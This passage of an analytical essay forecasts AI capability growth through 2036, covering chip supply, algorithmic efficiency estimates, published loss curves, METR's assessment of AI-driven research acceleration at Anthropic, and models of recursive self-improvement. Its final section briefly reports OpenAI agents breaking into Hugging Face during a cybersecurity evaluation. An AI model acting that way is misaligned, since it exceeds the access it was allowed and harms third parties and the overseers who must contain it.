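In another version of the model, algorithms depend on both experiments and people, so a company can partly make up for a shortage of chips by hiring. This version uses an estimate that labour accounts for about two thirds of the research input, and assumes that OpenAI's staff continues to grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

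Hiring might also slow, because the same investors pay for staff and chips. If the number of researchers stopped growing, then by the same estimates computing power would have to grow 47% a year for a tenfold gain in a decade. That is higher than 31%, but chips improving 28% a year would still provide more than half of it.

The assumption matters much more if AI systems can do the research themselves, because research labour could then grow far faster than any company can hire researchers. The model rules this out by design. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says that automated research might improve algorithms faster and faster on existing hardware, but calls a shortage of compute for experiments the best objection. If experiments are less of a bottleneck than Whitfill and colleagues assume, time horizons could keep growing quickly even after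 data centre construction slows.

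## Better algorithms

Developers can also improve a model by using their existing computing power more efficiently. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. "Algorithm" here loosely means nearly everything except the hardware, including the design of the network, the training procedure and the choice of training text.

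Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress range from less than a doubling a year to a tenfold gain a year. Even the slowest estimated pace would probably bring a tenfold gain in time horizon by 2036 if it lasted. Progress might not stay that fast if growth in computing power slowed, because some of the most valuable methods help mainly in large training runs.

### How researchers estimate it

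The simplest way to measure progress in algorithms is to find a later system that matches an earlier one and compare their training compute. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. This method works only where two systems perform equally well and someone has published the compute for both.

The other common method fits an equation to many models at once:

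capability = a + b × log10(training compute) + c × year.

Here b is the number of points gained from ten times the compute, and c is the number gained from a year of better methods at the same compute. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(c/b). If b is 10 and c is 5, that factor is √10, or about 3.2.

In 2024 Anson Ho and others fitted an equation to data on hundreds of language models and estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Developers also used more compute almost every year, so the equation cannot easily separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency might cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

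Ho and colleagues later used their benchmark-based capability scores to make a new estimate, a gain of about sixfold a year. They consider this broadly consistent with earlier results, though higher. One likely reason for the difference is that benchmark scores include the benefits of reinforcement learning, but measures of text prediction do not.

A slower but cleaner approach is to train models with old and new methods side by side. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They used up to 10^19 FLOP and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and better model recipes to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so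 together they were equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in compute over six years.

### How long a tenfold gain takes

Time horizon grows more slowly than efficiency. In the tests by Whitfill and colleagues, ten times the compute with the same algorithms made time horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, a tenfold gain in time horizon requires about 167 times the effective compute. The last column below shows how long better algorithms would take to supply that entire increase if training compute did not grow.

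| Estimate | Gain per year | Tenfold efficiency | Tenfold time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 4.3 years | 9.5 years |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | 3.6 years | 8.1 years |
| 2024 estimate cut by a factor of ten | 2.0 times | 3.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 2024 estimate, 2012–2023 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 5.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.9 years |
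| Rumoured company figure | 10 times | 1 year | 2.2 years |

The rumoured figure comes from Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, who mentions it without vouching for it.

Any gain above 67% a year would be enough. Every row exceeds that, although the first, which covers images, only just does. A sixfold gain each year would need to last only about three years. The last column is rough because it relies on Whitfill and colleagues' small sample of models.

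### The price of fixed performance

Users notice better algorithms mainly as lower prices. Altman says the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold each year, and it fell even faster between two OpenAI models. In March 2023 the company charged $30 for a million tokens of input to GPT-4. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model to which Ho and colleagues give a slightly higher capability score, 1.66 against 1.60. The price of input thus fell 200-fold in 16 months, and the price of output fell 100-fold. Small models often do better on benchmarks than in unusual work, so GPT-4o mini may not be as useful as GPT-4 for every task.

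Training efficiency explains only part of this. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model that needs a sixth of the training compute is only about 2.4 times smaller and cheaper to run. Chips that do 30% more work per dollar each year bring the yearly reduction in running cost to about 3.2-fold, well short of tenfold.

Developers can save more by training a small model on far more text than the rule recommends. This makes training less efficient, but the company pays for training once and for running the model every time somebody uses it. Patel and Han write that developers train leading models on as much as 100 times the recommended amount. Better software for running models and thinner profit margins probably also account for some of the fall in price. The price of a fixed level of performance can therefore drop tenfold in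 a year when training efficiency rises much less.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Their candidates included different ways of encoding each token's position in the text, keeping the network's internal values within a sensible range, and adjusting the parameters during training.

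Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results, including the change of basic design described below. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even after adding estimates from other research for methods they had not tested.

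They then looked for inventions whose value rises with compute. The main one was the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which nearly all leading language models now use. An older network called an LSTM reads one token at a time and must store anything it may use later in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer keeps the earlier tokens available. For each new token, it calculates how relevant every earlier one is and takes a weighted average of their information.

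The researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs in several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. At a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating these results to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gave the Transformer a 77-fold advantage.

A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM can keep growing with training compute, even if neither algorithm changes. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) for an LSTM and C^(−q) for a Transformer, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. To match an LSTM that used compute C, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(p/q), so the factor by which it reduces compute grows as C^(1 − p/q). If p/q were 0.8, every tenfold rise in compute would make that factor about 1.6 times larger.

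The second invention was a better way to divide compute between parameters and text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more as runs grew.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the better division of compute contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two inventions supplied 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

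If computing power had stopped growing in 2017, the Transformer would still have brought its 77-fold gain, but the later changes in the ablations would have brought less than a further tenfold gain over six years. That is below 47% a year, too slow for a tenfold gain in time horizon in a decade. In practice, the same inventions gave large and steady gains because training compute was growing about fourfold a year.

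This is a good reason to doubt that algorithmic efficiency would keep its pace if compute growth stopped, but the figures are less reliable than the experiments. The largest models in the study were thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The total also leaves out better training text, because Gundlach and colleagues thought the published estimates, a factor of three at most, were too uncertain. Patel and Han found a factor of 12 at a fixed compute budget.

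Their result has the opposite weakness. Selecting text carefully helps a small model a lot because it has little room for useless text, but a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that compute savings understate the value of better model designs, many of which exist to keep very large training runs from breaking down.

### How much the usual estimates are inflated

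Davidson, who studies whether AI research could speed itself up, accepts that growing compute inflates estimates of algorithmic progress but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports about 3.3-fold algorithmic progress.

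The company could remove the effect of growing compute by training a model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The bias is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across many years of compute growth.

Efficiency rises tenfold in 23 months if it grows 3.3-fold a year, and in 30 months if it grows 2.5-fold. The correction would greatly change a forecast of efficiency in 2036, but would barely affect whether efficiency rises tenfold by then. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the real numbers.

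### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly so that developers could use loss to agree on limits to development. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence models gain by learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of text.

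Predicting text and compressing it are exactly equivalent. A program that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in −log2(p) bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Prediction should also be linked to intelligence, though more loosely, because a reader who understands what a piece of software is for can guess its next line more often than one who knows only the grammar of the programming language.

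OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first and then by 17%.

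Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the usual pattern, in which loss falls as a power law in compute. If C is effective compute, then

loss = L0 + k × C^(−α),

where L0 is the part that no model can avoid and k and α are constants. With α = 0.05, every tenfold rise in effective compute removes about 11% of the avoidable loss. If that starts at 1.00, the first tenfold rise removes 0.11 and the fifth only 0.07. Steady exponential growth in effective compute should therefore produce a curve that flattens. For loss to fall seven times faster, effective compute has to go through at least seven times as many doublings a year. If it had been doubling once a year, it would now have to grow at least 128-fold.

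Much of this apparent burst of invention may be catching up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. *gw's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results all at once, and that the company had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs in the two years before. A long flat stretch followed by several delayed improvements would produce such a bend.

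Averaged over the four years, the two fitted lines give a fall of about 0.047 a year, and the recent pace is only about three times that. This is still fast, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reasonably takes the data as evidence that pretraining has not run out of improvements. But the factor of seven reflects OpenAI's slow years as much as its fast one, and it depends on how one draws the lines. METR's range for the factor is four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

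OpenAI says the sample of code used for the measurement is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects loss per token unless the company corrected for it.

### What loss leaves out

A model's pretraining loss is fixed before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At about five points per doubling of time horizon, the 22-point difference is equivalent to more than four doublings, so time horizon can grow tenfold with almost no change in pretraining loss.

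Loss also seems to improve at times without a matching change in benchmark scores. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index from METR shows a bend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use a long run of output tokens to work through a problem. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves, and if those gains slowed, an improvement in pretraining might not show up in the scores.

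Loss also does not directly measure whether a model follows instructions or does work that someone would pay for. Outsiders cannot use it to rank companies, because each company measures it on different text.

### Anthropic's curve and its smaller training runs

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve, which starts with the first Claude model in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes a large drop in loss for the November model. Kaplan, whose earlier advice on dividing compute needed correcting, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

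METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been flatter, so Anthropic's recent pace stands out less. This fits the view that OpenAI was partly catching up.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about five times that limit. Anthropic therefore produced better models than Grok 4 with at most a fifth of the compute, no more than 17 months later, an efficiency gain of at least threefold a year.

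Not all of that is progress over time, since one company may be better at training than another. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. Even so, the disclosure is strong evidence that the most capable models do not require the largest training runs.

### An independent source of progress or a by-product of compute

These results support two interpretations. Researchers may find better methods at a rate that doesn't depend on compute, in which case a chip shortage would slow AI only by limiting the size of training runs. Or better methods may result largely from growing compute, either because they help only in large runs or because researchers need a lot of compute to discover them.

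Anthropic's small training runs are evidence against the idea that methods pay off only in ever larger runs. They are not evidence against the idea that finding those methods depends on computing power for experiments, because the 10^26 FLOP covers a single training run and not the experiments before it. A 1.1 GW site like the one in Indiana could power about 650,000 H100 chips. At 400 trillion operations a second each, a realistic speed for training, they would finish such a run in less than five days. A company with sites of that size has plenty of computing power left for research, even after serving its customers. According to IT之家, McCandlish also stressed that computing power remains an important foundation for AI research and development.

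The by-product reading is probably closer to the truth for the experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress already assumes it. Even so, a tenfold gain in time horizon takes only 31% more computing power each year. It takes less if algorithmic progress is partly independent of computing power.

Past gains may not be a safe guide to the next ten years, though, because some can happen only once. Nobody can switch from LSTMs to Transformers again, and Patel and Han note that developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so far by selecting from it. If text written by models turns out to be a poor substitute, pretraining will lose a major source of progress. When OpenAI's pretraining stalled, reinforcement learning became the main source of gains for several years, but another replacement is not guaranteed. AI systems that run experiments themselves might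 find one sooner.

AI could still become ten times more capable if algorithms improved much more slowly than the table's estimates. Suppose AI's electricity supply stops growing and developers only replace old chips with new ones, which gives them about 12 times the computing power after ten years. Better algorithms would then have to supply the remaining factor of 14 in effective compute, or 30% a year, which is less than half the growth rate of the slowest estimate in the table.

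## AI systems that do AI research

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help more. It is the main reason to think that a tenfold gain could take months instead of years. On METR's latest trend, time horizon already grows tenfold in about a year. Doubling that pace would cut the time to about six months, and if each improvement raised the pace further, the next tenfold gain would come even sooner. The gains would come mainly from better algorithms, because AI can write and test software far faster than anyone can build a power station.

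### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from a single company. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up research and development (R&D) there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

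Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

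The main public figure is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index can show that models are gaining points twice as fast as before, but not that one model is twice as capable as another. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
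| AECI, other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the central estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The lower figure for all developers is a reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

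Unreleased models make a large difference to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer internal models rule out that explanation and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's time horizon chart, which covers released models from many developers, shows no doubling of pace over the same period, though METR also changed its tasks.

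METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

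All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because the reasons for it are redacted. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

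Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold at a factor of two, which is reached when AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

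### Whether AI or computing power did it

Training compute is only part of what a developer uses. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this changes the answer. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

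software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Doubling software progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. If labour and compute grow at the same rate, each only has to double. Labour then contributes a factor of about 1.46 and compute a factor of about 1.37, which multiply to 2. On this accounting, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%.

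The objection is good, but it relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than published figures for its R&D compute. One could also reply that AI deserves credit for making the extra compute worth buying. For a forecast, the distinction between speed-up from AI and speed-up from compute matters most after chip supply stops keeping up, because the speed-up from compute would then disappear.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

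Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's result how much help each researcher must be getting. If better algorithms and larger training runs each supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training runs keep growing at their old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

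Progress in algorithms depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

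Cotra compares ten times the labour here to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. It doesn't mean giving each researcher ten colleagues, since large teams lose time to coordination.

That is a demanding claim. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and did not help with the rest, the researcher would finish only twice as fast. Finishing ten times as fast requires AI to remove 90% of the working time. If Tadepalli is right that R&D compute also grew faster, METR's result could be explained by AI saving Anthropic's researchers much less time than this.

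### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before coding agents. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies that researchers at least doubled their total output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. That is a big assumption, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

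Anthropic also measures progress without counting lines of code, by asking each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. That is a 17-fold gain on a ratio scale in eleven months, though on a task where a program can measure success exactly. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

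### Experiments with researchers

Controlled trials would be better evidence than company figures, but they have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20% in the first half of 2025. It began a new trial that August with more programmers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they could not trust the results. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who expected AI to help them most were probably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

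METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

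This is a large gain between two models released in the same year, but it comes from one task with an exact measure of success. If each new model made every part of research 1.8 times faster than the last one did, four new models would make research 10.5 times faster. The trial does not show that choosing a research question or interpreting a surprising result speeds up in the same way, and models did poorly in METR's November tests of such judgement.

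### When the feedback loop accelerates

Better AI does more research, but each further improvement is also harder to find. Whether a machine able to design better machines would bring an intelligence explosion depends on which effect is stronger. An explosion is therefore not guaranteed, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" bring one.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. Progress then speeds up if doubling the total amount of research ever done more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if it less than doubles it.

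Suppose all research so far amounts to 100 units, and the AI researchers can do another 100 units in a year, doubling the total. The next doublings take 200 units, then 400, then 800. If each doubling makes the software three times as efficient, the AI researchers start their second round able to do 300 units a year and finish the 200 units in eight months, so progress accelerates. If each doubling makes the software only 1.5 times as efficient, they can do 150 units a year and need 16 months, so progress slows.

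| Round | Research needed | Accelerating: time taken | Accelerating: efficiency at the end | Fading: time taken | Fading: efficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 units | 12 months | 3 times | 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 200 units | 8 months | 9 times | 16 months | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 400 units | 5.3 months | 27 times | 21 months | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 800 units | 3.6 months | 81 times | 28 months | 5.1 times |

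After four rounds, the accelerating company has made its software 81 times as efficient in two years and five months. The fading company has taken six and a half years to make its software five times as efficient. If each doubling of research exactly doubled efficiency, every round would take 12 months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a tenfold gain in time horizon takes about 167 times the effective compute. The accelerating company would reach that during its fifth round, within 31 months. The fading company would need more than a century, so nearly all of its progress would have to come from new chips. Taken literally, the accelerating case also fits infinitely many rounds into 36 months, which no real company could do. Returns would eventually fall as the software approached the minimum computation that the work requires.

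### Forethought's case for acceleration on fixed hardware

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the loop could well be an accelerating one. The argument starts from a future AI system that can do every part of AI research. A company could run far more copies of such a system than there are leading human researchers, so progress would suddenly become much faster. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on the returns to research.

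To estimate the returns to research effort, Forethought compares how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. It estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is between estimates of eight months for training models and about four months for running them. It measures effort by the number of human researchers, which has probably grown more slowly. If so, each doubling of effort has more than doubled efficiency, and AI systems doing the research could keep the process going by themselves.

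The weak point is the measure of effort, because the number of researchers grew but they also had much more computing power for experiments. The next table shows how much this matters, using three growth rates: Forethought's two doublings of efficiency a year, the 1.6-fold yearly growth in staff that Whitfill and colleagues assumed for OpenAI, and fourfold growth in compute. The mixed row uses the weights in Greenblatt's formula.

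| What counts as research effort | Doublings of effort a year | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| Researchers and compute together | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| Compute | 2 | 1 |

The first row suggests an explosive loop, and the last puts it on the boundary. The middle row is well above one, but the loop still fades on fixed hardware because only the labour half of the effort grows. When efficiency doubles, labour doubles, and total effort rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. That raises efficiency about 1.8-fold, slightly less than the doubling needed to sustain the loop.

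Forethought lists the shortage of compute for experiments as one of two main obstacles, but replies that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as it does for everything else, doubling efficiency doubles the total effort, which in the mixed case raises efficiency almost threefold. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends largely on whether small experiments are good enough. Gundlach and colleagues' results count against Forethought's argument, because the most valuable inventions they studied showed their full worth only in large training runs.

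The other obstacle is that training a new model can take months. If each generation took three months, a company could produce only four a year, however quickly its AI researchers worked. Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten training, but whatever part of a gain a company uses for that can't also make the model better. If software becomes four times as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, a better one in the original time, or a slightly better one in somewhat less time.

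Training time currently looks like a less serious constraint than experiments. A site like the one in Indiana could finish a training run of the size Anthropic now uses in less than five days, but a company with thousands of AI researchers would want to run an almost unlimited number of experiments.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition more generally. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if

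(direct effect of current algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

The first term is normally below one, because good ideas become harder to find. If it is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by only 0.4%. The more capable AI that results from the improvement then has to add more than 0.6% for growth to accelerate without more staff or computing power.

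Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close the loop was to sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. They calculate that it would do so if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, a gain of 9% per point makes research 5.6 times as productive, while 15% makes it more than 16 times as productive.

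The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has been rising. They also warn that AI progress might accelerate only in narrow skills, such as making code run faster, with less improvement at the work most people want done. In that case, AI's time horizon on software tasks could grow tenfold in months while its usefulness for other work lagged years behind.

METR's assessment came out seven weeks later and makes the 9% look out of date. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a given rise in the index produces much more research labour than he had thought. He changed his mind less about what that labour achieves. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless unless compute also grows faster. But a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up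 at several times the present pace. METR's result does not rule that out, because the pace of progress has only doubled so far.

Davidson thinks an accelerating loop has become more likely but "could still go either way". That seems about right. AI companies have the data that would reduce this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

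### The AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted to METR's report more strongly than Davidson did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Roughly, they mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Individual forecasts of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

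The change came largely from Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which combines METR's doubled pace with its guess of 80%. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The speed-up is also about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very fast progress. They used several methods to work out what might follow.

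| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research judgement, continued | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research gain per index point, continued | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on task automation, continued | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up, continued | mid-2028 |

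The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share data. Most of them extend about a year of data from Anthropic, and the full model keeps only the runs that fit METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. If the true acceleration is the factor of 1.4 that METR found across all developers, and AI caused half of it, which is close to Tadepalli's upper limit, then AI is making progress only 1.2 times as fast. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

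The trend in judgement is especially doubtful because nobody has a reliable measure of how well AI chooses research questions. A superhuman researcher has to choose good questions as well as run good experiments, and METR found that AI cannot yet make major contributions alone in the areas of training where they matter most. A straight line through a few data points can reach the human level long before AI could replace a company's researchers.

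Lifland and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, they warn of possible errors, and they could not establish why their earlier model had failed. A model that put the chance of the latest observation below one in 25 may have errors that restricting its runs doesn't fix.

The reasons for doubting a 2027 date are much weaker when applied to the whole decade. Full automation of AI research could arrive eight years later than the group expects and still come before 2036. Even in the fading case, time horizon could still grow tenfold if chips and human researchers kept contributing as they have. An accelerating loop would leave less time to react, since several tenfold gains could occur within two or three years. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but they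 argue that companies and governments should.

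## Proposals to slow AI development on purpose

A forecast of a tenfold gain depends partly on whether people choose to keep developing AI. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both called for slower development, and both companies delayed some of their own training. These delays are short, and would postpone a tenfold gain on the time horizon measure by months, or perhaps a couple of years. A limit would have to last the whole decade to prevent such a gain until 2036, and a limit on training compute would probably also have to tighten as algorithms improved.

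### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

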